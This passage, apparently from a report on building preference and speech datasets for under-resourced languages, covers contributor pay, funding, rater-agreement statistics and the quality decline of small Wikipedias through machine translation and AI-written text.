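Some critics argue that volunteer language projects take advantage of people's goodwill. Piroth and Baker make this case against Translators without Borders, which they say presents itself as a charity but "operates as a corporate concern", with leaders drawn mainly from the translation industry. The same objection applies to AI data. If a Zulu dataset has an open licence, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can use it to improve a product it sells back to Zulu speakers.

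Companies already pay for similar work. In *Remote Hausa speakers test voice modes of AI models*, Productive Playhouse advertises for people to hold set conversations with chatbots in Hausa and rate them. A Hausa speaker on a volunteer site could do much the same work unpaid, and the same AI company might benefit. This difference in pay is especially hard to defend if the speaker is looking for work. Of the contributors to AfriVoices-KE, a paid project, 28% were unemployed and another 26% were students.

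One objection to payment is that it attracts people who care only about money, as the prizes did in the Basque arena. Paid speech projects seem to manage this by paying only for work that passes a check. In AfriVoices-KE, reviewers rejected between 1.5% and 17% of recordings, depending on the language and type of speech, almost always for problems such as noise or unclear speech. But reviewers can hear noise in a recording more easily than they can tell whether someone read both answers before choosing one.

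Paid work ends with the grant, but unpaid projects also end, as OpenAssistant did. Payment also caused problems for Wanzare and colleagues. To pay contributors, they needed their identities and phone numbers, which many were uncomfortable giving. Some people doubted the project's intentions or expected cash on the spot.

The fairness objection is strongest when the contributors are poor, the task is tedious and a company stands to profit. It is weaker when people choose the work as a hobby and know who may use the results. *TutlAit v1* (2026) recruited unpaid speakers of Moroccan Tamazight on LinkedIn and Instagram, told them it would release the data publicly, and let them have their contributions deleted at any time. This is reasonable for people who can spare the time, but recruiting volunteers this way will miss many who can't.

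### What paid projects pay

Karya, an Indian non-profit that grew out of research at Microsoft, treats language data as a way to reduce poverty. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Karya paid about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage. Karya also gives workers a share of the money when it resells their data. It limits how much each person can earn so that the work reaches more people, but a project that needs experienced judges would lose them just as they became skilled.

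AfriVoices-KE has published its rates for almost every role. The project collected about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages from about 4,700 people, and paid them $16 per validated hour. At 350 sentences per hour of raw audio, a validated hour of read speech takes 2.3 to 2.9 hours of recording, so the effective pay was roughly $5.60 to $7 an hour. Contributors averaged 39 minutes each, about eleven times the Common Voice average. Pay was only one reason for the difference, since local mobilizers also recruited people in person. For Maasai and Somali, the project paid coordinators about $5.40 for each recruit who completed an hour.

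*NaijaS2ST* (2026), a study of speech translation in Nigerian languages, did not rely on volunteers because it needed so many recordings. It paid over 250 people $15 each for about 250 sentences. Commercial rates can be similar. A 2024 advert on the job site Rise offered $15 an hour for recordings in Central-Eastern Niger Fulfulde and $20 for transcription.

| Project | Work | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
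| Karya | Language data tasks | About $5 an hour, plus a share of resales |
| Wanzare and colleagues | Recording | $16 per validated hour |
| Wanzare and colleagues | Transcribing | $38 an hour |
| Wanzare and colleagues | Reviewing transcripts | $27 an hour |
| *NaijaS2ST* | Recording about 250 sentences | $15 |
| *NaijaS2ST* | Translating | $0.50 a sentence |
| Rise | Recording | $15 an hour |
| Rise | Transcribing | $20 an hour |

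These rates can be used to estimate the cost of preference data, but not to rank employers, because they are for different units and countries. If three people judge each of 5,000 comparisons, at three to four minutes per judgment, the work takes 750 to 1,000 hours. That would cost $3,750 to $5,000 at Karya's rate and $11,250 to $15,000 at $15 an hour.

TWB Voice, a speech platform that the non-profit CLEAR Global launched in 2025, combines volunteering with pay. It draws on the same community of volunteer linguists that Piroth and Baker wrote about. Contributors earn points toward certificates and, above certain thresholds, money, according to CLEAR Global's *6.6 Recognition*, which does not give amounts. The project also publicly celebrated its "Voice Stars", because some people had joined to gain visibility and respect. Active contributors could move up to checking other people's recordings.

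TWB Voice's first project, in northeast Nigeria, had a 13-month timeline and aimed for 50 to 100 hours of speech in each of three languages. CLEAR Global's *1.2 TWB Voice* reports about 68 hours in Hausa and 62 in Kanuri, but only 15 in Shuwa Arabic. The Hausa total is several times what Common Voice had in early 2024, with a much smaller group of people. One obstacle in Shuwa Arabic was a shortage of text to read, which better rewards for speakers would not have solved. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* reports that the team found only about 1,500 usable sentences at the start and that linguists had to write more.

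### Coordinators, servers and the funders of 2026

Contributors' pay is often a small part of a project's costs. CLEAR Global's *TWB Voice* reports just over 111 validated hours for speech recognition and 20 for speech synthesis, from 135 contributors. At the AfriVoices-KE rate, the 111 hours would cost about $1,800. CLEAR Global's *3.3 Building your team* lists at least eleven people supporting those contributors, or about one for every twelve: a community lead, three language leads, a computational linguist, platform developers, a data protection lead, two project managers and an evaluation specialist. Finance and other departments also helped.

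Some of these people probably worked part-time, and the first project on a new platform needs more staff than the tenth. CLEAR Global says that smaller teams can combine roles. But even one coordinator's salary for 13 months would probably exceed $1,800. The language leads were sometimes overloaded because they managed volunteers as well as checking language. A project that relies on a volunteer for that job may lose the person everyone else depends on.

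It therefore makes sense to decide separately whether to pay the people who judge answers and the people who keep the project running. Most large volunteer projects pay the second group or rely on a company, university or state to do so. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, but the Wikimedia Foundation employs engineers and runs the servers. The volunteers' judgments would be just as voluntary if a Zulu coordinator were paid, and the salary would give the coordinator time to answer messages, hold events and thank people, which the Wikipedia experiments suggest is worthwhile.

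In 2026, funders offered more money for this sort of work, though mostly for other kinds of data. LINGUA Africa is a joint programme of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane hub. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) lists the programme's maximum cash grants as $50,000 for creating data, $100,000 for models or tools and $250,000 for practical applications, plus computing credits. A $50,000 data grant could cover 5,000 comparisons with three judges each, even at $15 an hour, and leave at least $35,000 for coordination and other costs.

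Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 projects the programme chose, which cover more than 50 languages in 47 countries. They include a Kinyarwanda tutor for health workers by Digital Umuganda and a World Health Organization project in ten languages, one of which is Zulu. Most of the projects concern speech, medicine or farming, and none of the descriptions mentions preference data. Some projects may collect it later to improve their tools, but an organizer who wants Zulu speakers to compare chatbot answers would still have to find another funder or make a case for funding the work.

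The largest alliance so far was announced on 21 September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Karya, Masakhane, Digital Umuganda and Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets. The signatories aim to enable 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years.

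The joint text, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises open data, consent and investment in local organizations so that "value flows back to participating communities". It contains no budget or rates of pay. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised. The members have yet to settle how they will govern the coalition. The week before, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming in general rather than for language data.

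Five years is longer than most projects volunteers have worked on. If members paid coordinators and provided free access to models for part of that time, small communities could run a campaign every year without raising money from scratch each time. Paying for one large round of data instead would give the communities a better dataset in 2027, but they would have nobody to update it in 2030.

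## Checking judgments when few people know the language

A developer who receives 5,000 Zulu votes cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters read both answers or knew Zulu. For English, a company can hire a hundred more raters to check the first hundred. A Zulu or Sindhi project may already have recruited everyone who is willing to check, so it has to find errors without taking much more of their time.

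### From votes to labels

Checking starts with written guidelines, before anyone votes. OpenAssistant's guidelines, which Kilcher and colleagues print in full, told volunteers to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, to ignore length, and to skip rating a reply if they could not tell whether it was true. Skipping is especially useful in a small language, where nobody else may be available to correct a guess.

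Organizers can also mix in test items with known answers, such as a good Zulu answer next to one in Xhosa, a closely related language. Someone who fails several of these is careless, dishonest or not a Zulu speaker. *Taxi1500* (2023), a dataset of Bible verses sorted by topic, used a test that takes less work, comparing each worker's labels with the majority vote of all the workers. This works only if the majority is usually right.

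The next safeguard is a second speaker, who either judges the same comparison independently or reviews the first speaker's work. Aya relied on review, which was impossible in languages with one volunteer. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), 51 volunteers checked web text in about 70 languages. Where they could find no speaker, they made educated guesses with dictionaries and web searches. A hundred sentences could take them up to two hours, while an English speaker could check a hundred clean English sentences in under two minutes. A dictionary can show that a text isn't Zulu, but it helps little in deciding which of two Zulu answers is more polite.

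Finally, the project merges conflicting votes and removes bad-faith accounts. OpenAssistant's moderation seems to have worked. In a sample of 74,781 messages, an automatic detector gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that moderators kept. But the detector supported only five of the project's 35 languages, so Kilcher and colleagues could not run this check on the other 30.

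### What overlap buys

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time and the raters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

The same calculation gives about 90% for five raters and 93% for seven. Voting helps only if raters are right more than half the time. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

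Two raters are no more accurate than one if a coin toss settles their disagreements. If each is right 75% of the time and they err independently, both are right 56% of the time and they disagree 37.5% of the time. The toss picks the right label in half of those disagreements, which brings overall accuracy back to 75%. But a second rater does help identify which labels to trust, because the labels both raters agree on are right 90% of the time.

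Having several people judge the same comparison also uses up judgments that could have covered new ones. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, n labels carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. When e is 0.25, 15,000 comparisons judged once carry about as much information as 3,750 correct labels, while 5,000 judged three times and decided by majority vote carry about as much as 2,360. Single judgments look better for training, but a project that collects only single judgments cannot estimate e. A sensible compromise is to have three people judge 500 of the 5,000 comparisons and one person judge each of the rest. That takes 6,000 judgments instead of 15,000 and still lets the organizers estimate how often people disagree.

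### Krippendorff's alpha

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all A-or-B choices, so raw agreement looks better than it is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between people who labelled the same items and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had matched labels to items. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

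In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels drawn at random would differ with probability

Dₑ = 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time but do barely better than chance.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies the usual cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha, which treat 0.80 and above as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable. Preference judgments can score far lower. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people re-judged comparisons from an existing preference dataset. Their alpha was 0.25, and they matched the original choice 59% of the time.

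Independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would produce an alpha of 0.25. They would agree on 62.5% of comparisons, and if A and B won equally often, alpha would be 1 − 0.375/0.5 = 0.25. So 75% is a realistic accuracy to plan with if all the disagreements are mistakes, though careful people with different tastes could produce the same alpha.

Alpha can also be low because one label is much more common than the other. In four datasets that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined, fewer than 14% of labels were positive. People agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45 because most of that agreement would have happened by chance. A Zulu project that asked whether answers were insulting would probably have this problem, but one that asked people to choose between two answers would not, as long as the website randomized which answer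 appeared on which side.

Dropping the items people disagree about raises alpha. *Taxi1500* could have raised its alpha from 0.44 to 0.83 by doing this, but its dataset would have been smaller. A high alpha therefore means little unless the project also reports how much data it dropped.

Many datasets for smaller languages don't report how often annotators agreed. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked 25 single-language portions of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found an agreement figure for only six. On kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the two Hausa figures were 0.66 and 0.75, while the Swahili ones ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. The 0.13 came from local fact-checkers who sorted passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous.

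Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the fact-checkers, because the scale was designed to compare countries and may not match the distinctions Kenyans make. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison with Hausa is also uneven, because the Hausa figures use a version of kappa that tends to be higher when one label dominates.

Volunteers can agree well when the task is clear. For *Hope Speech detection in under-resourced Kannada language* (2021), at least three volunteers labelled each batch of comments, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.75.

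### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts everyone equally, as does the ranked-pairs method that OpenAssistant used. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative for estimating the truth about patients from conflicting records. Their method estimates each rater's reliability and the true labels together, with neither known in advance.

It usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step estimates the true label of each item from the raters' error rates:

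P(truth is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(answer 1 | k) × θ₂(answer 2 | k) × …

Here πₖ is how common label k is overall, and θ₁(answer 1 | k) is the chance that rater 1 gives the answer they gave when the truth is k. The other step uses those estimates to recalculate the error rates:

θᵣ(j | k) = expected number of items where rater r said j and the truth is k / expected number of items where the truth is k

The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

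Suppose Nomsa, Sipho and Themba judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 45. Nomsa is the odd one out on 13, Sipho on 21 and Themba on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, give each person a single accuracy, whichever answer is better. Judged against the majority, Nomsa is right 87% of the time and the other two 79%. On the 13 comparisons where she stands alone, the first calculation is

Nomsa is right: 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.038

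Nomsa is wrong: 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.081

This gives her a 32% chance of being right. But Sipho and Themba disagree so often that later rounds lower their estimated accuracy. The estimates settle at 90% for Nomsa and 70% for each of the men. The same calculation then gives 0.081 for Nomsa being right and 0.049 for her being wrong, or a 62% chance that she is right, so the method switches all 13 labels to her answer. If the final estimates are correct, about 90 of the 100 labels are now right, compared with 87 by majority vote.

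A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found a similar gain of 3.0 to 3.5 points when all the raters were honest, and 6 to 7 points when some were hostile. A simpler rule that gave more weight to raters who usually agreed with the consensus did no better than a plain majority when each item had three votes. The consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, so it was a poor standard for judging raters.

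Dawid–Skene can do worse than a majority vote when raters are good at different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives the example of raters who are experts on only one type of item. The method gives their answers extra weight on every type, so a Zulu nurse who is excellent on medical questions may outvote farmers on a question about cattle.

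Other methods also estimate how hard each item is. The simplest one that Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested predicts that

P(a rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

so a rater with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1. On six crowdsourced datasets, methods of this kind were steadier than most of the alternatives, but none was best everywhere. A small project can reasonably use plain Dawid–Skene and look by hand at the labels it changes.

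All these methods need a fair number of judgments from each person, so they can assess regular volunteers but not occasional visitors. The average voter in the Basque arena cast fewer than eight votes. Even if someone cast eight votes and organizers knew the right answer to each, a measured accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

### One rater, two raters and shared mistakes

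Alpha compares labels from different raters, so nobody can calculate it when each item has only one rater. Most arena votes have the same problem, however many there are. Visitors to compar:IA write their own requests, so usually nobody else judges the same pair of answers. An arena could easily fix this by occasionally asking a visitor to judge a comparison from somebody else's conversation.

The agreement rate between two raters doesn't show who is making the mistakes. If they agree on 70% of comparisons, one may be perfect and the other right 70% of the time, or both may be right 82% of the time. A third rater largely solves this, because three raters form three pairs, and the three agreement rates are enough to estimate each rater's accuracy.

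If a language has only one volunteer, organizers can repeat some comparisons a few weeks later with the sides swapped. Changed answers suggest carelessness or a close call, but this check won't catch a misunderstanding that the volunteer repeats. A brief review by an outsider is little better. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project in which one native speaker per language checked 20 sampled translations. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 20 items, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A clean sample of 100 would lower that limit to 3%.

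Shared mistakes are harder to detect. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption of Dawid–Skene is that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Friends who went to the same school, or contributors who consult the same chatbot, break that assumption. The table compares independent raters with raters who all make the same mistake on 15% of comparisons. In both columns, each rater is right 75% of the time.

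| Raters per comparison | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, same mistake on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| 7 | 93% | 85% |

When raters share mistakes, adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 85%. Shared mistakes also raise alpha from 0.25 to about 0.65, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. An organizer who looked only at alpha would conclude that the worse dataset was much better. To find shared mistakes, a project needs someone from outside the group, such as a speaker from another region or a teacher of the language.

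### Using a model as a second reader

An AI judge can provide some of the missing overlap. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes adding a model's labels to Dawid–Skene as if the model were another rater who had labelled every item. A project with two speakers can use a model as the third rater it needs.

The model's limited accuracy in small languages is less of a problem if it is used only to select labels for a second review. Suppose a Hausa speaker is right on 90% of 5,000 comparisons, a model is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 1,700 comparisons, which include 350 of the speaker's 500 mistakes. A second speaker can therefore find 70% of the mistakes by reviewing only 34% of the comparisons. The reviewer should not see the model's choice before judging, or they may start to repeat its mistakes.

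The 70% is close to a real figure. Onuoha and colleagues report that a model judge agreed with people 69.4% of the time on TukaBench, a Hausa safety test.

Automatic checks are useful only if somebody acts on them. In the project with one reviewer per language, software scored the translations for quality, with a pass mark of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the project released the Hausa documents anyway.

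### Mistakes and real differences

So far, every comparison has had a right answer, which is reasonable to assume for arithmetic or Zulu noun endings but not for much of what makes an answer good. A pensioner in rural KwaZulu-Natal and a student in Soweto may read an answer full of English loanwords carefully and still disagree about whether it is natural or sloppy. People also differ over how formally to address an elder, whether advice about a funeral should mention the ancestors, and what counts as a fair account of a political party.

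Expertise does not always settle such questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and trained experts' ratings of how empathetic messages were. Their agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 on a version of kappa, with a median of 0.33. The crowd workers had no training in the experts' theories and may have given people credit for good intentions. They were often wrong if the task is to apply a theory of empathy, but their opinion may be more useful for predicting whether a condolence letter will comfort an ordinary reader. The study did not include volunteers, so it does not show whether they would have been closer to the experts.

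Majority voting removes most of a minority's judgments. Suppose 20% of speakers prefer the formal answer, 80% prefer the casual one, and five random speakers vote. The formal answer wins only if at least three of the five belong to the minority, which happens about 6% of the time. A model trained on these majority labels would learn that hardly anyone likes formal answers. Dawid–Skene can make this worse by treating minority voters as unreliable and giving their votes less weight on other questions too.

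In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested methods of combining judgments, using simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. Their alternative, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and is still designed to detect careless raters within it. It recovered most of the minority's labels with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest older method.

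NUTMEG requires a group label for each rater and enough raters from each group. If 20% of raters belong to a minority group and each item gets five raters at random, about a third of the items will have no minority rater. A Zulu project with 40 volunteers could perhaps separate two broad groups, such as older and younger speakers, but not combinations of age, region and religion.

Filtering out spammers can also remove honest raters who disagree with the majority. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which the spammers were already known. One had 123 people rating harmful language, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas the filters targeted people who disagreed with the rest.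 Removing more than about 5% of raters pushed the average answers away from those of the honest raters. In a project with 40 volunteers, staying below 5% means removing at most one person.

Organizers can use evidence other than disagreement to distinguish careless voters from those with different preferences. Someone who fails to notice the Xhosa answer, always picks the left-hand side or votes after two seconds is probably not reading. Someone who passes those tests but regularly prefers formal answers has a preference worth recording. Publishing every individual vote also helps, because later users can then combine the votes differently.

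### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

Even attentive voters may respond to how an answer looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined this in 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, leaving out ties. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with measurements of each answer's style:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

As before, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The two β terms are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers. Δ_f is how much more of style feature f answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. After fitting the formula to the votes, the researchers ranked the models by β, which leaves out the part of their success associated with style.

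With all the features included, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, which is a 52.6% chance instead of 50% against an otherwise equal answer. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, or a 53.9% chance. Bold text, headings, lists and length tend to occur together, so their separate effects are uncertain. When bold text was the only style feature included, it was associated with 27.0% higher odds. The association was also much weaker in longer conversations, at 3.1% after two or more user turns compared with 15.8% after one.

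These small effects add up across thousands of votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the public leaderboard in July 2026, compar:IA's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better than the raw one. They compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. On the broadest, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The fully adjusted ranking also correlated less with five of the other six tests, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. Clear structure may be part of what makes an answer good,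 in which case the adjustment removes some of the quality the ranking is meant to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that change the formatting while keeping the words the same. Termignon and colleagues call the site's rankings indicative rather than definitive.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins, because the researchers treated all the votes as independent although some people voted many times. They had to do this because the released data does not identify users.

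A small arena could not measure these effects. With 127,092 votes, the margin of error on the 11.0% for bold text was about 2.4 points. With 5,000 votes it would be about 12 points, so the effect would be indistinguishable from zero. The vocabulary measure would also need adapting for Zulu, because it counts distinct words and Zulu often uses prefixes and suffixes where English or French would use separate words. A Zulu project would do better to show every answer in plain text, which removes the influence of bold type without any statistics.

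## How volunteer data loses quality over time

A Zulu dataset can pass every check at release and still get worse. Contributors may add machine-generated text, judgments of this year's models become less useful for training next year's, and errors survive if too few speakers read the data. Wikipedia's smaller editions, some of them two decades old, show how errors and machine-generated text build up.

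### Too few readers to notice

Scots, a close relative of English, has had a Wikipedia since 2005. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote nearly 23,000 articles for the site, which had about 55,000 in 2018. Much of his Scots was English with the spelling changed to suggest a Scottish accent. He seems to have meant well. According to *News and notes* (2020) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, he apologized and stopped editing once people told him how poor his Scots was.

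Scots speakers had been complaining for years, according to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), and in 2014 one Wikipedia editor proposed closing the site, thinking it was a practical joke. Little changed until August 2020, when a Reddit user called Ultach posted about the articles and newspapers picked up the story. Any fluent speaker could recognize the bad Scots, but the site had only one active administrator besides the teenager.

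That administrator answered questions on Reddit's Scotland forum and asked for help. Wikipedia editors discussed using a bot to undo the affected articles in bulk, and Scots speakers reviewed the text. The number of articles fell to about 40,000 in 2021 and 34,000 in late 2026. The cleanup was easier because one account had written so many of the bad articles and Wikipedia records who made every edit. A dataset can be repaired the same way if it gives each contributor a permanent code, which need not reveal a name. Without these codes, a developer who finds careless votes cannot remove the same person's other votes.

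Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines with about 20 million speakers, has the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of them. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) explains that Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist who is not fluent in Cebuano, wrote a few hundred sentence templates with his wife, a native speaker. The bot filled the templates with facts from databases, mostly about species and places.

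Philippine Wikipedia editors found grammatical errors in many of the articles and factual errors in some. The edition has 245 active users. If they split the articles equally and spent five minutes on each, checking them all once would take each user about 2,080 hours, a year of full-time work. In 2018 someone proposed deleting the whole edition, including the few articles people had written, but the Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed this and the proposal failed. A small group has tried to improve the articles, partly by working with Johansson on the bot, but one Philippine editor told Phiddian there was too much for volunteers to do alone.

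Johansson had hoped that so many articles would attract readers and then editors. They did not, and he has largely left the bot idle since 2021. Vice's *The world's second largest Wikipedia is written almost entirely by one bot* reports that the bot had already stopped creating articles in Waray because Waray editors could not agree on whether they wanted them. Tagalog editors cut their edition from about 80,000 articles to about half that by removing short ones, which made the rest easier to maintain.

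Errors are easier to correct in articles made from templates than in AI-written ones. Fixing one faulty template and rerunning the bot could correct thousands of articles, whereas somebody has to read each AI-written article separately.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia had too few contributors to maintain even a small site. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 that it had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of it around 2021. He deleted almost all of them because hardly any of their writers spoke Greenlandic, but machine-made articles kept arriving. Wehr eventually asked for the edition to close, and Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed on 12 September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a repost of the committee's decision, notes that only one or two of the language's roughly 60,000 speakers had contributed in two decades,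 and that AI tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trying out new editions.

Even smaller languages have done better. Inari Sámi, which has a few hundred speakers in Finland, got a Wikipedia edition in 2020. The committee approves a new edition only after several users have been active in the Incubator for some time, according to Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world congratulations Inari Sámi Wikipedia* (2020). Nawat has 1,135 native speakers, all counted in El Salvador's 2024 census. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) credits the Nawat edition to a collective of elders, other native speakers and learners, who spent several years running workshops on inventing new words and translating the site's menus.

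Both editions are success stories that could still decline. Having several editors doesn't guarantee quality either, since a group of insiders took over the much larger Croatian Wikipedia. But a Zulu project could sensibly copy the Incubator's rule and wait until several speakers are regularly active before calling a dataset finished.

### The translation loop

Errors on a small Wikipedia spread because developers train models on its text. Suppose someone machine-translates an English article into Swahili and publishes it uncorrected. A crawler collects the page as Swahili text, and a developer uses it to train a new translation model. The model learns the mistakes as ordinary Swahili, and someone uses it to translate another article for the same Wikipedia.

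A simple formula shows how much damage this can do. Let a be the share of sentences that a translation model would get wrong if it learned only from human writing, and m the share of its training text that came from the previous model. If it also picks up that model's errors in proportion to m, then

new error rate = a + m × old error rate

If a model's own error rate (a) is 10% and the machine-made share of its training text (m) is 40%, the total error rate rises from 10% to 14%, then to 15.6%, and levels off at about 16.7%. With m at 80%, it climbs to 50%. A steady supply of human writing therefore limits the damage, and so does better technology. If a later model's own error rate is 5%, the total falls from 16.7% to 11.7% in one generation, even with m still at 40%.

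The 40% figure is realistic for Swahili Wikipedia. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 articles across many language editions. It flagged articles that bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had created, and articles whose recent edits were mostly by bots. These made up 13.3% of the articles overall, but 41.5% of those in Swahili (44 of 106). Some of the flagged translations may be good, since people can correct a draft before publishing it. The audit also missed translations that people had pasted in from elsewhere. Volunteers in four African languages told *MIT Technology Review* they estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

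The wider web had the same problem before chatbots were widely used. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations, using pages crawled between 2017 and 2020. A translated sentence appeared in an average of 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most data, and 8.6 for the ten with the least. Sentences that appeared in many languages also tended to be worse translations. Those in eight or more averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality score, compared with 74.5 for those in two, which suggests that machines had produced them in bulk. Many seemed to come from low-effort English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably translated to earn advertising money.

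Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the evidence for small languages is indirect. Their method could still help a Zulu project clean its text. A sentence with close matches in eight other languages is suspicious, and software can find such sentences without a Zulu speaker's help.

AI writing has since added to the machine-translated text on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, where it had been rising by nearly 5 percentage points a year. The 17.0% is for all other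 languages combined, so the share in Zulu could be quite different.

### AI answers in tasks meant for people

Contributors can also add machine-generated text directly to a dataset. In an early study, published in 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a purpose-built detector, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up the same year, about 30% did. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

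Those rates are now out of date, since the models have changed and people use them much more commonly. They also come from people paid by the task, who gain from finishing quickly. Later estimates mostly cover published text. Phiddian cites two for Wikipedia, one of 1% or 2% and another of up to 5%. A volunteer project would probably have a lower rate than Mechanical Turk, but some OpenAssistant users pasted in ChatGPT's answers even though they could earn only points.

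Votes are harder to check than writing. A volunteer who asks a chatbot which of two Zulu answers is better leaves no text to examine, only a choice of A or B. If volunteers cast 30% of their votes this way, that share of the data is AI feedback labelled as human judgment. The loss is greatest where speakers and chatbots disagree, as they did about the harshness of *utoto* in Swahili, because those cases make human votes worth collecting. An organizer could include a few comparisons that speakers are known to judge differently from the leading chatbots, then talk to anyone who agrees with the chatbots every time.

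Detectors are unlikely to solve this in a small language. Visokay and colleagues tested one that caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. Suppose 10 of 100 Zulu writers use AI, and a detector catches 15% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest writers. On average it flags 1.5 AI users and 1.8 honest writers, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A project can easily lose one of its best volunteers over a false accusation. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it, though the author denies using AI.

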